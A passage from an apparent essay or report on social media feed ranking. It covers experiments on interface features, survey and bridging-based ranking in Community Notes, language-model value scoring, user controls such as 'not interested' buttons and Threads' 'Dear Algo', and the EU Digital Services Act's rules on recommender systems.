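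Experiments that isolate infinite scroll are harder to find. Lyngs and colleagues (2020) came close in a study of 58 students, some of whom used Facebook with its news feed removed. These students found it easier to stay on task, but some worried about missing information. Removing the feed takes away both its ranking and its endless length, so the study can't show which of them was the distraction.

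The app one sec makes people wait a moment when they open an app they have chosen to use less, then lets them choose whether to continue. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. After the pause, users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open the target app, and by the sixth week they made 37% fewer attempts than in the first. This fits the idea that many visits begin on impulse. However, the users already wanted to cut down, the study compared them with their own earlier behaviour, and Riedel developed one sec.

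The largest of these experiments, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022) by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, tested how much people would restrict their own phone use. The economists recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and let some of them set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Someone with full control over their use would gain nothing from such a limit, and nobody was paid to set one. Yet over 12 weeks, the participants who could set limits spent 22 minutes a day less on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, a drop of 16%.

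The economists paid another group $2.50 for every hour its members cut from their use over about three weeks. Use fell by 39% during that time. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that using these apps is partly a habit. Allcott and his co-authors put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

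That estimate depends on the model's assumptions. It doesn't show how much of the problem comes from ranking and how much from the interface, because participants used the same apps with the same feeds. It does show that a tool that changes neither can reduce a large part of the problem.

### The company's objective at another level

Those who blame objectives have a good reply to the evidence on interfaces, which is that platforms put autoplay and notifications through the same A/B tests as ranking changes. Making a feed chronological therefore doesn't remove the engagement objective, because platforms still use it to choose the layout, alerts and defaults.

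The reply is persuasive about why these features survive, but it changes what the claim about objectives means. A company could rank posts by how satisfied users say they are and still judge every launch by daily visits. Its feed would have a new objective, but autoplay and notifications would stay as they were. Changing the ranking's objective is therefore not enough to deal with compulsive use. Managers would also have to accept fewer visits, or someone else would have to restrict the features directly, as courts and regulators are now trying to do.

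An organisation's aims only partly determine its interface, as Mastodon illustrates. The non-profit that develops Mastodon sells no advertising. For years it left out quote posts, which let people repost something with a comment, because its founder thought they encouraged hostility. It added them in 2025, with a setting that lets authors decide who may quote their posts. A company that judged features by the number of replies would probably have added them much sooner. But Mastodon also has notifications and a timeline that keeps loading as the user scrolls. Many people find these features convenient, and their presence on Mastodon shows that they don't depend on an advertising business.

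The reply also can't account for Usenet, where people insulted each other at about the same rate as they later did on Twitter, even though no company was testing features to raise visits.

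## Ranking by surveys, cross-group approval and stated values

A new ranking objective would change which posts spread, though it wouldn't remove autoplay or stop people from following their own side. Critics of engagement ranking therefore have to say what a feed should maximise instead. Most proposals ask users what was worth seeing, favour posts that people from opposing camps approve of, or use a language model to identify the values each post expresses. A platform can rank by such a signal alone or add it to the weighted sum alongside predicted engagement.

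### Predicting survey answers

To rank by survey, a platform asks a small random sample of users about a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time. Engineers train a model to predict the answer from the post, the user and their past behaviour. The system then uses the model to predict an answer for every candidate post, multiplies the prediction by a weight and adds the result to the post's score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues already used surveys of this kind.

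The main advantage of surveys is random sampling. A small minority of users produces most likes and comments, and some people like or comment tactically, whereas a random survey includes people who never comment. Surveys can also collect information that a like doesn't provide. Someone who likes a photo of a singer at an awards show may care about the singer, the show or the singer's dress.

However, the predictions are weak. One platform told the workshop that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. If 60% of all answers are "yes", a well-calibrated model with that correlation would give roughly two thirds of posts a chance of "yes" between 50% and 70%, so the survey term makes only a small difference between posts' scores unless it has a large weight. In the earlier example with Twitter's 2023 weights for likes and replies, the provocative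 Post B scored 0.24 higher than Post A. If the model predicts a 70% chance that the user will call A worth her time and a 50% chance for B, the survey term needs a weight above 1.2, more than twice the weight of a like, to put A first.

The errors also vary by subject and by person. Several platforms found that the same model performed differently across subjects such as cats and politics. Stray and colleagues add that people often answer casually and that demographic groups tend to answer questions differently. Asking people at random doesn't solve this, because those who choose to answer may still be unusual.

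The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Workshop participants said it was hard to get anything but a four or a five on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" sets a low bar. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Participants also got different answers when they asked whether someone liked a post than when they asked whether it was good for the world, so whoever writes the question partly decides what the feed should promote.

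Most public evidence on the results comes from Facebook's internal documents. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The company has also used surveys to judge other signals. In 2022, it tested giving weight to predictions that a user would dismiss a post by tapping the X in its corner. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. These results are encouraging, but outsiders can't check them, and Stray and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that there was essentially no public research on the technique.

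### Approval from people who usually disagree

A survey model ranks items by each user's own judgement, so it may promote attacks on the other side to users who like them. Bridging-based ranking avoids this by favouring items approved of by people who usually disagree with each other. The largest system of this kind is X's Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Community Notes uses bridging to choose which notes to publish rather than to rank the feed, but its formula is public and would work for posts too. Twitter originally published notes by simple majority and switched to bridging on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems.

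Each rating counts as 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful). The software models it as a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is in general. The two factors place raters and notes on a single line, and their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side of the line's midpoint and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval that generosity and shared viewpoint don't account for. The software has no data on anyone's politics. It finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, so people who rate notes alike end up close together on the line.

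X publishes a Community Note if its intercept is above 0.40 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, as Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. The production system adds further checks.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.3 and there are 100 raters, none of them unusually generous or strict. Ninety have a factor of +1 and ten have a factor of −1. Three notes get these ratings:

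| Note | Helpful votes from the 90 | Helpful votes from the 10 | Overall approval | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 72 | 8 | 80% | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 90 | None of them rated it | 100% | about 0.12 | about 0.58 |

For Note A, the model has to predict 1 for the large group and 0 for the small one. An intercept of 0.20 and a factor of 0.50 do this exactly, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Because the factor accounts for the large group's approval, the intercept stays low and X doesn't publish the note, despite 90% approval. Note B has less support overall, but both groups approve of it at the same rate. Shared viewpoint therefore can't explain the ratings, so all the extra approval goes into the intercept and X publishes the note.

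Note C is harder because any intercept and factor that add up to 0.7 would fit its ratings. The software chooses among these combinations by penalising large numbers, and it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*). It therefore attributes most of the approval to the raters' shared viewpoint, so a note can't pass with votes from only one camp, however many there are.

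Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) observe in *Two Fault Lines* that ordinary recommenders use the same mathematics as bridging for the opposite purpose. Ordinary recommenders use the product of the factors to find items close to each user's own position, whereas bridging sets that term aside and uses what remains.

A platform could apply the formula to a feed by treating likes as ratings. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that drew reactions from a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than comments that appealed to one side. But the bridging rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used software to assess each post instead of votes from opposing camps, so their small effects on polarization don't show what the formula would do in a feed.

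### How well Community Notes works

Few Community Notes are published. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.85 million notes on X in data up to January 2025. X was showing 7.9% of them and had rejected 4.0%. The other 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings, although about 60% of all ratings were "helpful". Meta reported that it publishes about 6% of its notes.

Notes are also slow to appear, with an average delay of 26 hours cited by Truong and her co-authors. By then, most people who will see the post have seen it. They also cite a finding that 74% of misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note never displayed one. Notes seem to reduce resharing once they appear, but the evidence is weaker for the first hours after posting, when most of the spread happens.

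A Community Note on X can lose its cross-group approval after it is published. Chuai and his co-authors followed 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared after losing their status. Once a note was public, many more people rated it. Raters with views like the note author's mostly supported it, and those with opposing views mostly voted against it. Notes about politics or health, and notes on posts by influential accounts, were more likely to disappear. Some of these reversals may have been right, since later raters can spot errors that earlier ones missed, but the split between the two groups suggests that partisanship played a large part.

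Another limitation is that the model places viewpoints on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 212.9 million ratings from X's June 2026 data, giving each rater and note two factors. The first axis matched left and right. They interpret the second, which was largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. X's one-line model records these divisive notes as having little appeal and loses the information that people at one end of the second axis find them helpful.

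Adding the axis wouldn't be enough to get these notes published, because their intercepts stay low in both versions, and some may not deserve to be published. But the result shows that who counts as "people who usually disagree" depends on which disagreements the engineers allow the model to represent.

Notes from small language communities are also published less often. The publication rate for notes in Greek script was 7.76%, compared with 10.85% worldwide. With the number of ratings per note held constant, the Greek rate rises to 11.68%, so the gap comes from a shortage of raters, not from how the formula treats Greek notes. Hindi was the only language still below the worldwide rate after this adjustment.

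Truong's team tested the algorithm on simulated raters, so they knew which notes were helpful. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When each note got a more realistic number of ratings, it withheld over 40% in every condition tested. The simulations differed in other ways too, but a lack of ratings plausibly explains much of the difference, and it would fit the large share of real notes that are still waiting.

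Requiring agreement across camps makes it useless to flood a note with votes from one side, but it doesn't prevent all manipulation. In Truong's simulations, 5–20% of raters could block helpful notes they targeted. Selvam and colleagues found that small coordinated groups could push some weak notes over the threshold in the core model. Four of Selvam's co-authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the team says X has since added defences.

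No voting rule can make up for notes that nobody writes. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, compares this problem with Wikipedia's, since volunteers there also decide which subjects to cover.

A feed could tolerate some of these weaknesses better than a fact-checking system. It ranks posts without needing a minimum score, so a post with a middling intercept could still appear. Speed would be a bigger problem, because a feed must rank a post before people from both camps have reacted to it. Engineers would probably have to predict cross-group approval, and those predictions would contain errors, as predictions of survey responses do.

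### Scoring posts for values

Language models can rate a post before anyone has reacted to it. Chenyan Jia and co-authors used one to rate political posts on a list of antidemocratic attitudes from political science, then moved posts with high total scores down the feed. Piccardi's field experiment on X used the same approach.

Such a ranker has no basis for ranking recipes or holiday photos. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of values meant to cover a whole feed. It comes from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges 19 basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and concern for everyone's welfare, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

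GPT-4o reads the text, images and links of each post and scores how strongly it expresses each of the 19 values, from 0 (absent) to 6 (strongly expressed). Each value also has a weight between −1 and 1. The system multiplies each value's score by its weight and adds up the results to get the post's total. Suppose caring has a weight of 1, wealth has a weight of −0.5 and the other values have a weight of 0. A post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 points, and a post that scores 1 for caring and 6 for wealth gets −2. The system sorts the feed by these totals and does not use predicted engagement. However, all the posts come from X's "For You" feed, so they have already passed through X's own ranking.

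The researchers checked the scores against 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled. The model's score differed from the mean human score by 0.95 points on average, while one person's score differed from the mean of the others by 1.07. The model was therefore at least as reliable as one human reader, but an error of about a point is large on a seven-point scale.

The scale also fails to distinguish posts that attack a value from posts that have nothing to do with it, since both get a 0. If a user gives tolerance a high weight, the ranker will move up posts that promote tolerance, but it will treat a bigoted post the same as a cat photo unless their scores on other values differ.

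Two experiments tested whether people could recognise feeds ranked by a particular value. In the first, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then compared pairs of feeds built from the same pool of about 270 posts from their own X feed, one ranked by a value they held strongly and the other in X's order, and said which contained more of that value. They were right in 76.1% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 90% for caring but only 47% for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting other people.

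In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several. The researchers had planned to test whether recognition declined steadily with each extra slider, and they found no significant trend. They compared one slider with several only afterwards, so that difference is weaker evidence. Recognition stayed above chance even with all 19 sliders available.

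A feed that mixes many values may be hard to describe, but people could still like it. The experiments tested whether participants could tell the feeds apart, not whether they preferred the new one or were better off with it. Most of the 47 people who could move every slider chose weights that resembled their questionnaire answers, but they had just filled in the questionnaire. This leaves open whether users should set such weights at all, and how many would bother.

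### News feeds that follow an editor's mix

A news recommender that learns from clicks may fill the page with crime and celebrities, while the editors want readers to see some politics. In *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) propose a correction called NAILS that needs no retraining.

The publisher first measures what share of its recommendations goes to each category, then sets the shares it wants. NAILS multiplies each article's predicted probability of a click by the target share divided by the current share. If the editors want to cut sport from 30% to 15% and raise politics from 20% to 30%, every sports article's probability halves and every politics article's grows by half. A reader with a 40% predicted chance of opening a sports story and a 20% chance of opening a political one then has corrected figures of 20%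 and 30%, so politics comes first. For a keen sports fan with chances of 60% and 10%, the corrected figures are 30% and 15%, so sport stays on top. The software then rescales the results to add up to one, which doesn't affect the order. A further setting mixes the corrected ranking with the original one.

The researchers tested NAILS on past data from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, whose publisher employs two of them. One target was the mix of articles that editors had made available for recommendation, and the other gave every category an equal share, so that music counted as much as news. Moving towards the editors' mix slightly improved the system's predictions of which articles people had clicked on, while moving towards equal shares generally made them worse.

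NAILS did not come close to either target in individual readers' top ten articles. For the editors' mix, it reduced the gap between the recommended mix and the target from 3.80 to 3.42 at best, where zero is a perfect match. CaliRec, an older method that builds each list article by article to match the target, reduced the gap to 0.50. NAILS did better when all readers' recommendations were pooled, which is closer to what it was designed for.

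The claim that NAILS barely affects engagement still needs a live test, because past clicks can't show how readers would react to a changed page. Categories are also a crude measure of editorial aims. A crime story may expose a corrupt police force or merely describe a gruesome murder, and NAILS treats both the same.

### Who chooses the values

Each of these methods requires someone to make a choice that the mathematics doesn't settle: the survey question, the disagreements worth bridging, the list of values or the target mix. At most companies, product staff make that choice. In an example from Stray and his co-authors, staff considering a change to increase news diversity look for ways it could backfire, write a definition of diversity for paid raters to apply, train a model on the ratings and test it. If they launch it, they limit how much later changes may reduce diversity.

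That account assumes someone has already decided that diversity matters. Stray and colleagues offer no procedure for making that decision and list it among the field's open problems. Platform staff have the data and can act quickly, but they answer to managers who also track visits and revenue. Staff also have more power than a written policy suggests, because a goal such as "safety" has no effect on the ranking until someone decides exactly which posts count as hate speech.

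Editors bring professional norms and a public reputation. Ranking by their ratings, as the Swedish public broadcaster does, works for an organisation that produces a limited number of stories and has told the public what it stands for. A social media company has too many posts for editors to rate, and its users didn't choose it for its editorial line. Even at a newspaper, software may not follow the editors' considered view. In the test of NAILS, the researchers inferred the editors' aims from the available articles instead of asking them.

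Expert lists widen the discussion beyond one company. Stray and his co-authors combined four earlier collections of values, including one from a large BBC study of its users, and discussed them at a workshop with about 40 people. Of the 29 who gave their background, 14 came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities. Almost all worked in the United States, so the organisers added ideas from sources such as African philosophy and feminist ethics. The final list has about thirty values, including privacy, accuracy, awe and tradition.

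Such a list helps designers notice what they have left out, but it doesn't show how to resolve conflicts between its entries. One person's free expression can make others feel unsafe. If a system can infer that a user has an eating disorder, its designers must decide whether to withhold the diet videos she asks for. Experts can describe these conflicts well, but that doesn't give them special authority to decide for everyone else.

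Public deliberation has a better claim to that authority. Stray and colleagues mention juries of users and citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear arguments and decide. In one project, the people affected helped design a system that matches surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. They could see who gained and lost from each rule. A global feed, by contrast, has billions of users with little in common. Stray and colleagues say these methods are not yet well developed for recommender systems.

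Voting also requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which options go to a vote, whose votes count, and which rights a majority can't override.

### The objection that any choice is political

Critics can object that these methods favour some views over others. For example, a company that moves down posts a language model classifies as antidemocratic takes sides in arguments about what democracy requires. The model may also be biased, and Jahanbakhsh and her co-authors cite research that found language models favour Western and left-leaning views. They also recognise that a government or platform could use their method to impose its values on a whole population.

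Supporters respond that ranking by engagement is a choice too. In the feeds of the 47 participants who could move every slider, X's own ranking displayed pleasure and novelty most strongly. Values focused on the self scored 4.14 on average, and those focused on other people scored 1.55. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that engagement ranking favours individualistic values. But they had no chronological feed for comparison, so their figures can't show whether the ranking caused the difference. People may simply post more about fun than about duty. The supporters' argument doesn't depend on those figures, however. When Twitter's staff gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, they made a judgement about what should spread, whether or not they thought of it as one.

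This argument rebuts the claim that engagement is neutral, but it doesn't show that every other choice is equally acceptable. A weight on replies may favour quarrels, but it applies to every opinion alike. A classifier for antidemocratic attitudes requires a judgement about what each post means, so people who distrust the company have more reason to fear it. Bridging is less open to this objection because it needs no list of approved views, but it is biased towards what opposing camps already accept. That can disadvantage an accurate claim that one camp rejects, or a minority's complaint that most people would rather not hear.

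Stray and colleagues argue that a good measure must also be legitimate, meaning that the people it affects can accept how it came about. Two measures that predict an outcome equally well may differ in legitimacy. X publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes, so two researchers in Cyprus could refit the model and argue that it overlooks a second kind of disagreement. Outsiders can't do the same for a survey model if the company keeps its questions, answers and weight private.

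## Letting users set the objective themselves

A platform could avoid choosing one set of values for everybody by letting each user decide what her feed should favour. The available controls differ in how much influence they give her over the ranking. A feedback button lets her object to one post, and topic settings let her see more or less of a whole subject. A choice between feeds lets her swap one company-made ranking for another. Plain-language instructions let her describe what she wants, and third-party ranking lets her have someone other than the platform rank her feed.

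### Feedback buttons

Recommender systems usually treat a tap on "not interested" as evidence rather than as a command. On X, for example, these taps help the model predict which later posts the user will reject. Suppose one tap raises the predicted chance that a user will reject similar posts from 0.1% to 1%. Under X's August 2026 weights, each of those posts loses about 0.39 points from its score, as much as a 78% chance of a like would add. But if the user likes a similar post the next week, the model revises its predictions again.

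The largest early test of such buttons was Mozilla's 2022 study of YouTube, *Does this button work?* For the study, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each video. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own controls in the background, which the researchers had assigned at random. Research assistants and a machine learning model then judged whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos.

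| YouTube control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

One volunteer removed a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough. Videos with nearly identical titles kept appearing for three months, and eventually the cookie dough video came back too.

In a later test, the same buttons ranked in almost the opposite order of effectiveness. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used bots, with data from August 2022. Each bot watched 40 videos on one subject, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, and then repeatedly used a single method to try to get rid of that subject. "Not interested" worked best and removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage. No method made much difference to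 the recommendations beside a video.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. The bots rejected one matching video after another and watched nothing similar, while Mozilla's volunteers could keep watching videos like the ones they had rejected. The studies also counted different things. Many of the videos that most resemble a rejected one probably come from the same channel, so blocking the channel would do well in Mozilla's test. It would be less effective at removing a subject that dozens of channels cover. Together, the studies suggest that "not interested" can clear a subject from the homepage for someone very persistent, but that ordinary use achieves far less.

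Many people never use the controls that platforms give them. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults and found that 44% didn't know YouTube had a "not interested" button. Most of those who knew about it had used it, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5.

On TikTok the "not interested" button is harder to find, since users have to open the share menu or press and hold the video. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* tested it on copied accounts with an interest in cooking. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "not interested", about the same as for an account with no history.

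The researchers then ran fifteen longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. After rejecting a subject for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again. The subject returned strongly in 11 of the 15 tests for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 for those that had used the button. It is hard to say whether TikTok did anything wrong in those cases, because a person who watches betting videos again may have changed her mind or slipped, and her viewing looks the same either way.

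These figures also come from bots with an unusually narrow focus. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, which also used bots, examined the data TikTok held on their accounts and found signs that the recommender may have ignored some of their explicit actions.

### Topic settings and a choice of feeds

Topic settings let a user state an interest in advance, whereas a button only lets her respond to a post she has already seen. Instagram launched a topic setting called "Your Algorithm" in the United States in December 2025, at first only for Reels, its short videos. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), the user opens a list of the interests that an AI system has inferred from her activity, then picks or types in subjects she wants to see more or less of. Instagram extended the tool to its Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed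 in June. Lindsey Gamble's marketing blog post *Threads Tests ‘Dear Algo’ Feature* describes TikTok's "Manage Topics" and YouTube's "Customize Your Feed" as comparable.

Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026) quotes Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, on the reason for the change. He wrote that people once controlled their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but as recommendations took over, "that tool quietly stopped working". The new setting doesn't restore that control. Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users can't tell it to show them more posts from accounts they follow. Later that month, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that Instagram's next experiments still left out some of users' biggest requests.

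Topic settings also leave most of the objective unchanged. A user who asks for more cooking videos may still get the ones predicted to keep her watching longest.

Switching feeds changes more, as the field experiments with chronological feeds showed. X has "For you" and "Following" tabs, and some laws now require large platforms to offer an unpersonalised option. Meta's *User Control* lists a Facebook tab for updates from friends, and custom feeds for chosen topics or people on Threads, Meta's rival to X. But users who switch between tabs can choose only among objectives the company has already built.

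### Plain-language instructions

Language models let users ask for things no engineer had planned. In February 2026, Meta launched "Dear Algo" on Threads in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see more or less of, and Threads adjusts her feed for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) suggests using it to follow a live basketball game or avoid spoilers for a television show.

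This design suits a short-term interest, such as a basketball game, better than a lasting problem. A person recovering from an eating disorder would have to repeat her request publicly every three days. Social Media Today notes that users have to follow different people and topics to make a change last. Neither the announcement of "Dear Algo" nor Instagram's account of its topic tool includes figures on how many people use the tools or how much their feeds change.

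*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting users give lasting instructions to a language model, with every instruction logged in their settings. Users could later edit or delete any entry, or adjust it with "up" and "down" controls if the algorithm had done too little or overreacted. The proposal is meant for people who habitually open low-quality posts and then find their feeds full of them.

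Writing a good instruction is hard. A user who asks for less politics may not have considered whether she wants to lose posts about her children's school board. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that people often miss such gaps and edge cases when they define a feed, and they developed a guided interview to identify them. *PILOT* (2025) describes a prototype that translates an ordinary request into sources, filters and weights, and adds them only after the user accepts the proposal. A user who reads the proposed rules can therefore catch a misunderstanding before it affects her feed.

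### Third-party ranking

All these controls still run on the platform's own ranking system. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets users subscribe to feeds that other people have built. The builder's server chooses and orders the posts, and the Bluesky app displays them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention two tools, Skyfeed and Graze, for building such feeds. Bluesky also lets users subscribe to separate moderation services.

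The builder of a Bluesky feed can choose which posts are considered as well as how they are ranked, because the feed can draw on public posts from the whole network. The browser extensions used in field experiments mostly reorder posts that a platform has already selected.

Third-party ranking lets outside builders choose the objective, but they won't necessarily choose a better one. A builder can still rank by likes, or favour a political cause without disclosing it. Predicting a user's reactions requires data on their behaviour, and sharing that data with several outside services creates a privacy problem that a single platform doesn't have.

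### What it takes to steer an engagement-maximising feed

If a platform keeps its engagement objective, a user who wants something else has to work against it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much effort that takes. The model uses the two-selves account of users, in which the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive self decides for how long.

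In one of his examples, a listener wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens to the singer for 20 minutes at a time on average, and to calm music for 10. While she is working, each recommendation of calm music is worth 10 to her and each recommendation of the singer is worth 8. If she accepts whatever the system recommends, a system that maximises listening time will recommend the singer, even if it has correctly identified her as someone who prefers calm music.

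She can change this only by refusing to listen. The system's expected gain from recommending the singer is 20 minutes multiplied by the probability that she accepts, so she has to refuse more than half the time before the system does better by recommending calm music. Each time she refuses, she misses songs she would have enjoyed.

Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how far ahead she looks. In the model, she values anything she gets one recommendation later at γ times its present value, where γ is between 0 and 1. If she keeps accepting the singer, she gets 8 now and 8 every time after that. If she refuses, she gets nothing now and 10 every time after that. (One refusal is enough in this case, because people who really prefer the singer never refuse.) With r(a) as the value of the tempting item and r(b) as the value of the better one, refusing pays if γ × r(b) is greater than r(a).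 Shirali rewrites this as a condition on her effective horizon, which is roughly the number of future recommendations she takes into account:

1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

The listener needs a horizon of more than 5 to turn the singer down. Someone with a shorter horizon keeps accepting him, so the system has no reason to stop recommending him. The people who look the least far ahead therefore get the feed that suits the platform. The outcome also depends on how common the listener's taste is. If enough listeners wanted calm music and would turn the singer down, the system would recommend calm music first, and nobody would have to refuse anything.

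A button reduces the burden. Suppose a click that costs the listener 1 tells the system that she dislikes a recommendation. The click identifies her, so she no longer has to refuse outright and can still accept the singer almost half the time. The table shows the horizon she needs for three values of the tempting item, with calm music still worth 10:

| Value of the tempting item | Horizon needed without a button | Horizon needed with a button |
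|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.5 |

Clicking to reject a recommendation doesn't work by itself. If a user rejected a singer but then accepted him every time he was recommended, the system would still gain more from recommending him. A typed instruction would fail for the same reason, unless the company made the ranking follow it even when that reduced engagement. TikTok seems to do something like this with its button for rejecting videos, since the feeds of bots that used it changed even though the bots watched each unwanted video before rejecting it.

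As the table shows, the required horizon is longest when the two items are almost equally good and the user loses least by giving in. If the tempting item were worth nothing to her, any amount of foresight would be enough. The model therefore explains why feeds are somewhat worse than they could be better than it explains serious harm. It contains no data, and it assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system knows how each type of user behaves. It also leaves out creators, and Shirali points out that a platform could reduce the burden on users by changing its objective.

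### The case for choice and its limits

The strongest argument for user control is that people want different things for good reasons. Platforms typically demote misinformation, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some users wanted to avoid it entirely, while others wanted to see what their friends and relatives were reading so they could discuss it with them. Central rules also produce mistakes. For example, members of minority groups who repeat racist abuse to condemn it report that platforms have treated their posts as hate speech. If users set their own rules, nobody has to make these decisions for everyone.

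User control could also change feeds a great deal. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reranked 188 X feeds by their users' values, the new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average correlation of 0.06 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation).

Few people change their defaults, however, and most participants in the 2023 experiment on X had kept the ranked feed. Social Media Today predicts people won't use Instagram's topic settings and suggests Meta is counting on this, but offers no data. Low use may be partly due to how companies present their controls, since Android users did cut back when economists offered them daily time limits. A company that wanted people to use a feed control could ask about it when they sign up instead of putting it in a menu.

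Even when used well, controls would mainly protect the people who use them. The simulated feed in the Twitter audit suggested that people object to hostility mainly when their own side is the target. If someone filters out abuse aimed at her, people who enjoy such posts can still ask for more, which would also reward those who write them.

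## Regulation of signals, defaults and design features

Companies decide which controls to offer and where to put them, and most people keep the default settings. Legislators have therefore begun to regulate feeds directly. A law can make a company explain its ranking, assess the harm the ranking may cause, offer a second feed, change a default, switch off part of the interface or stop using a particular signal. Most of these rules still let the company choose the ranking's objective.

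The European Union has the most extensive regulation in this area. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, imposes duties on online platforms, with heavier ones for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the heavier duties.

### Disclosure

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most important criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them from the part of the app where the ranked items appear.

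The article doesn't require numbers, so a platform can write that it considers what a user has watched, liked and followed. That is much less than X disclosed when it published its weights.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also require companies to publish the basic principles and main workings of their systems. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file further details with the authorities, including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. The rules also require companies to promote "mainstream values" and forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

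### Risk assessment

Under Article 34, the largest platforms must assess every year how their services contribute to broad risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The assessment must cover the design of their recommender systems. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks, which may include changing the interface and testing and adapting the recommender.

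These two articles let the Commission challenge a ranking even though no law defines a good one. But they leave the company to assess its own product first, and it has little reason to look hard for harm. Independent auditors check the assessment each year, and they can be strict. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub still refused to introduce site-wide age verification. Scott and Jahangir also point out that the reports only measure companies against the risks the DSA names and don't address whether they are keeping users safe.

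If the Commission suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings and may issue preliminary findings. The company can then read the file and reply, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The case may end in a decision with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or in promises from the company. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that Meta avoided a fine in a separate case, about how users report illegal content, by agreeing to simplify the process.

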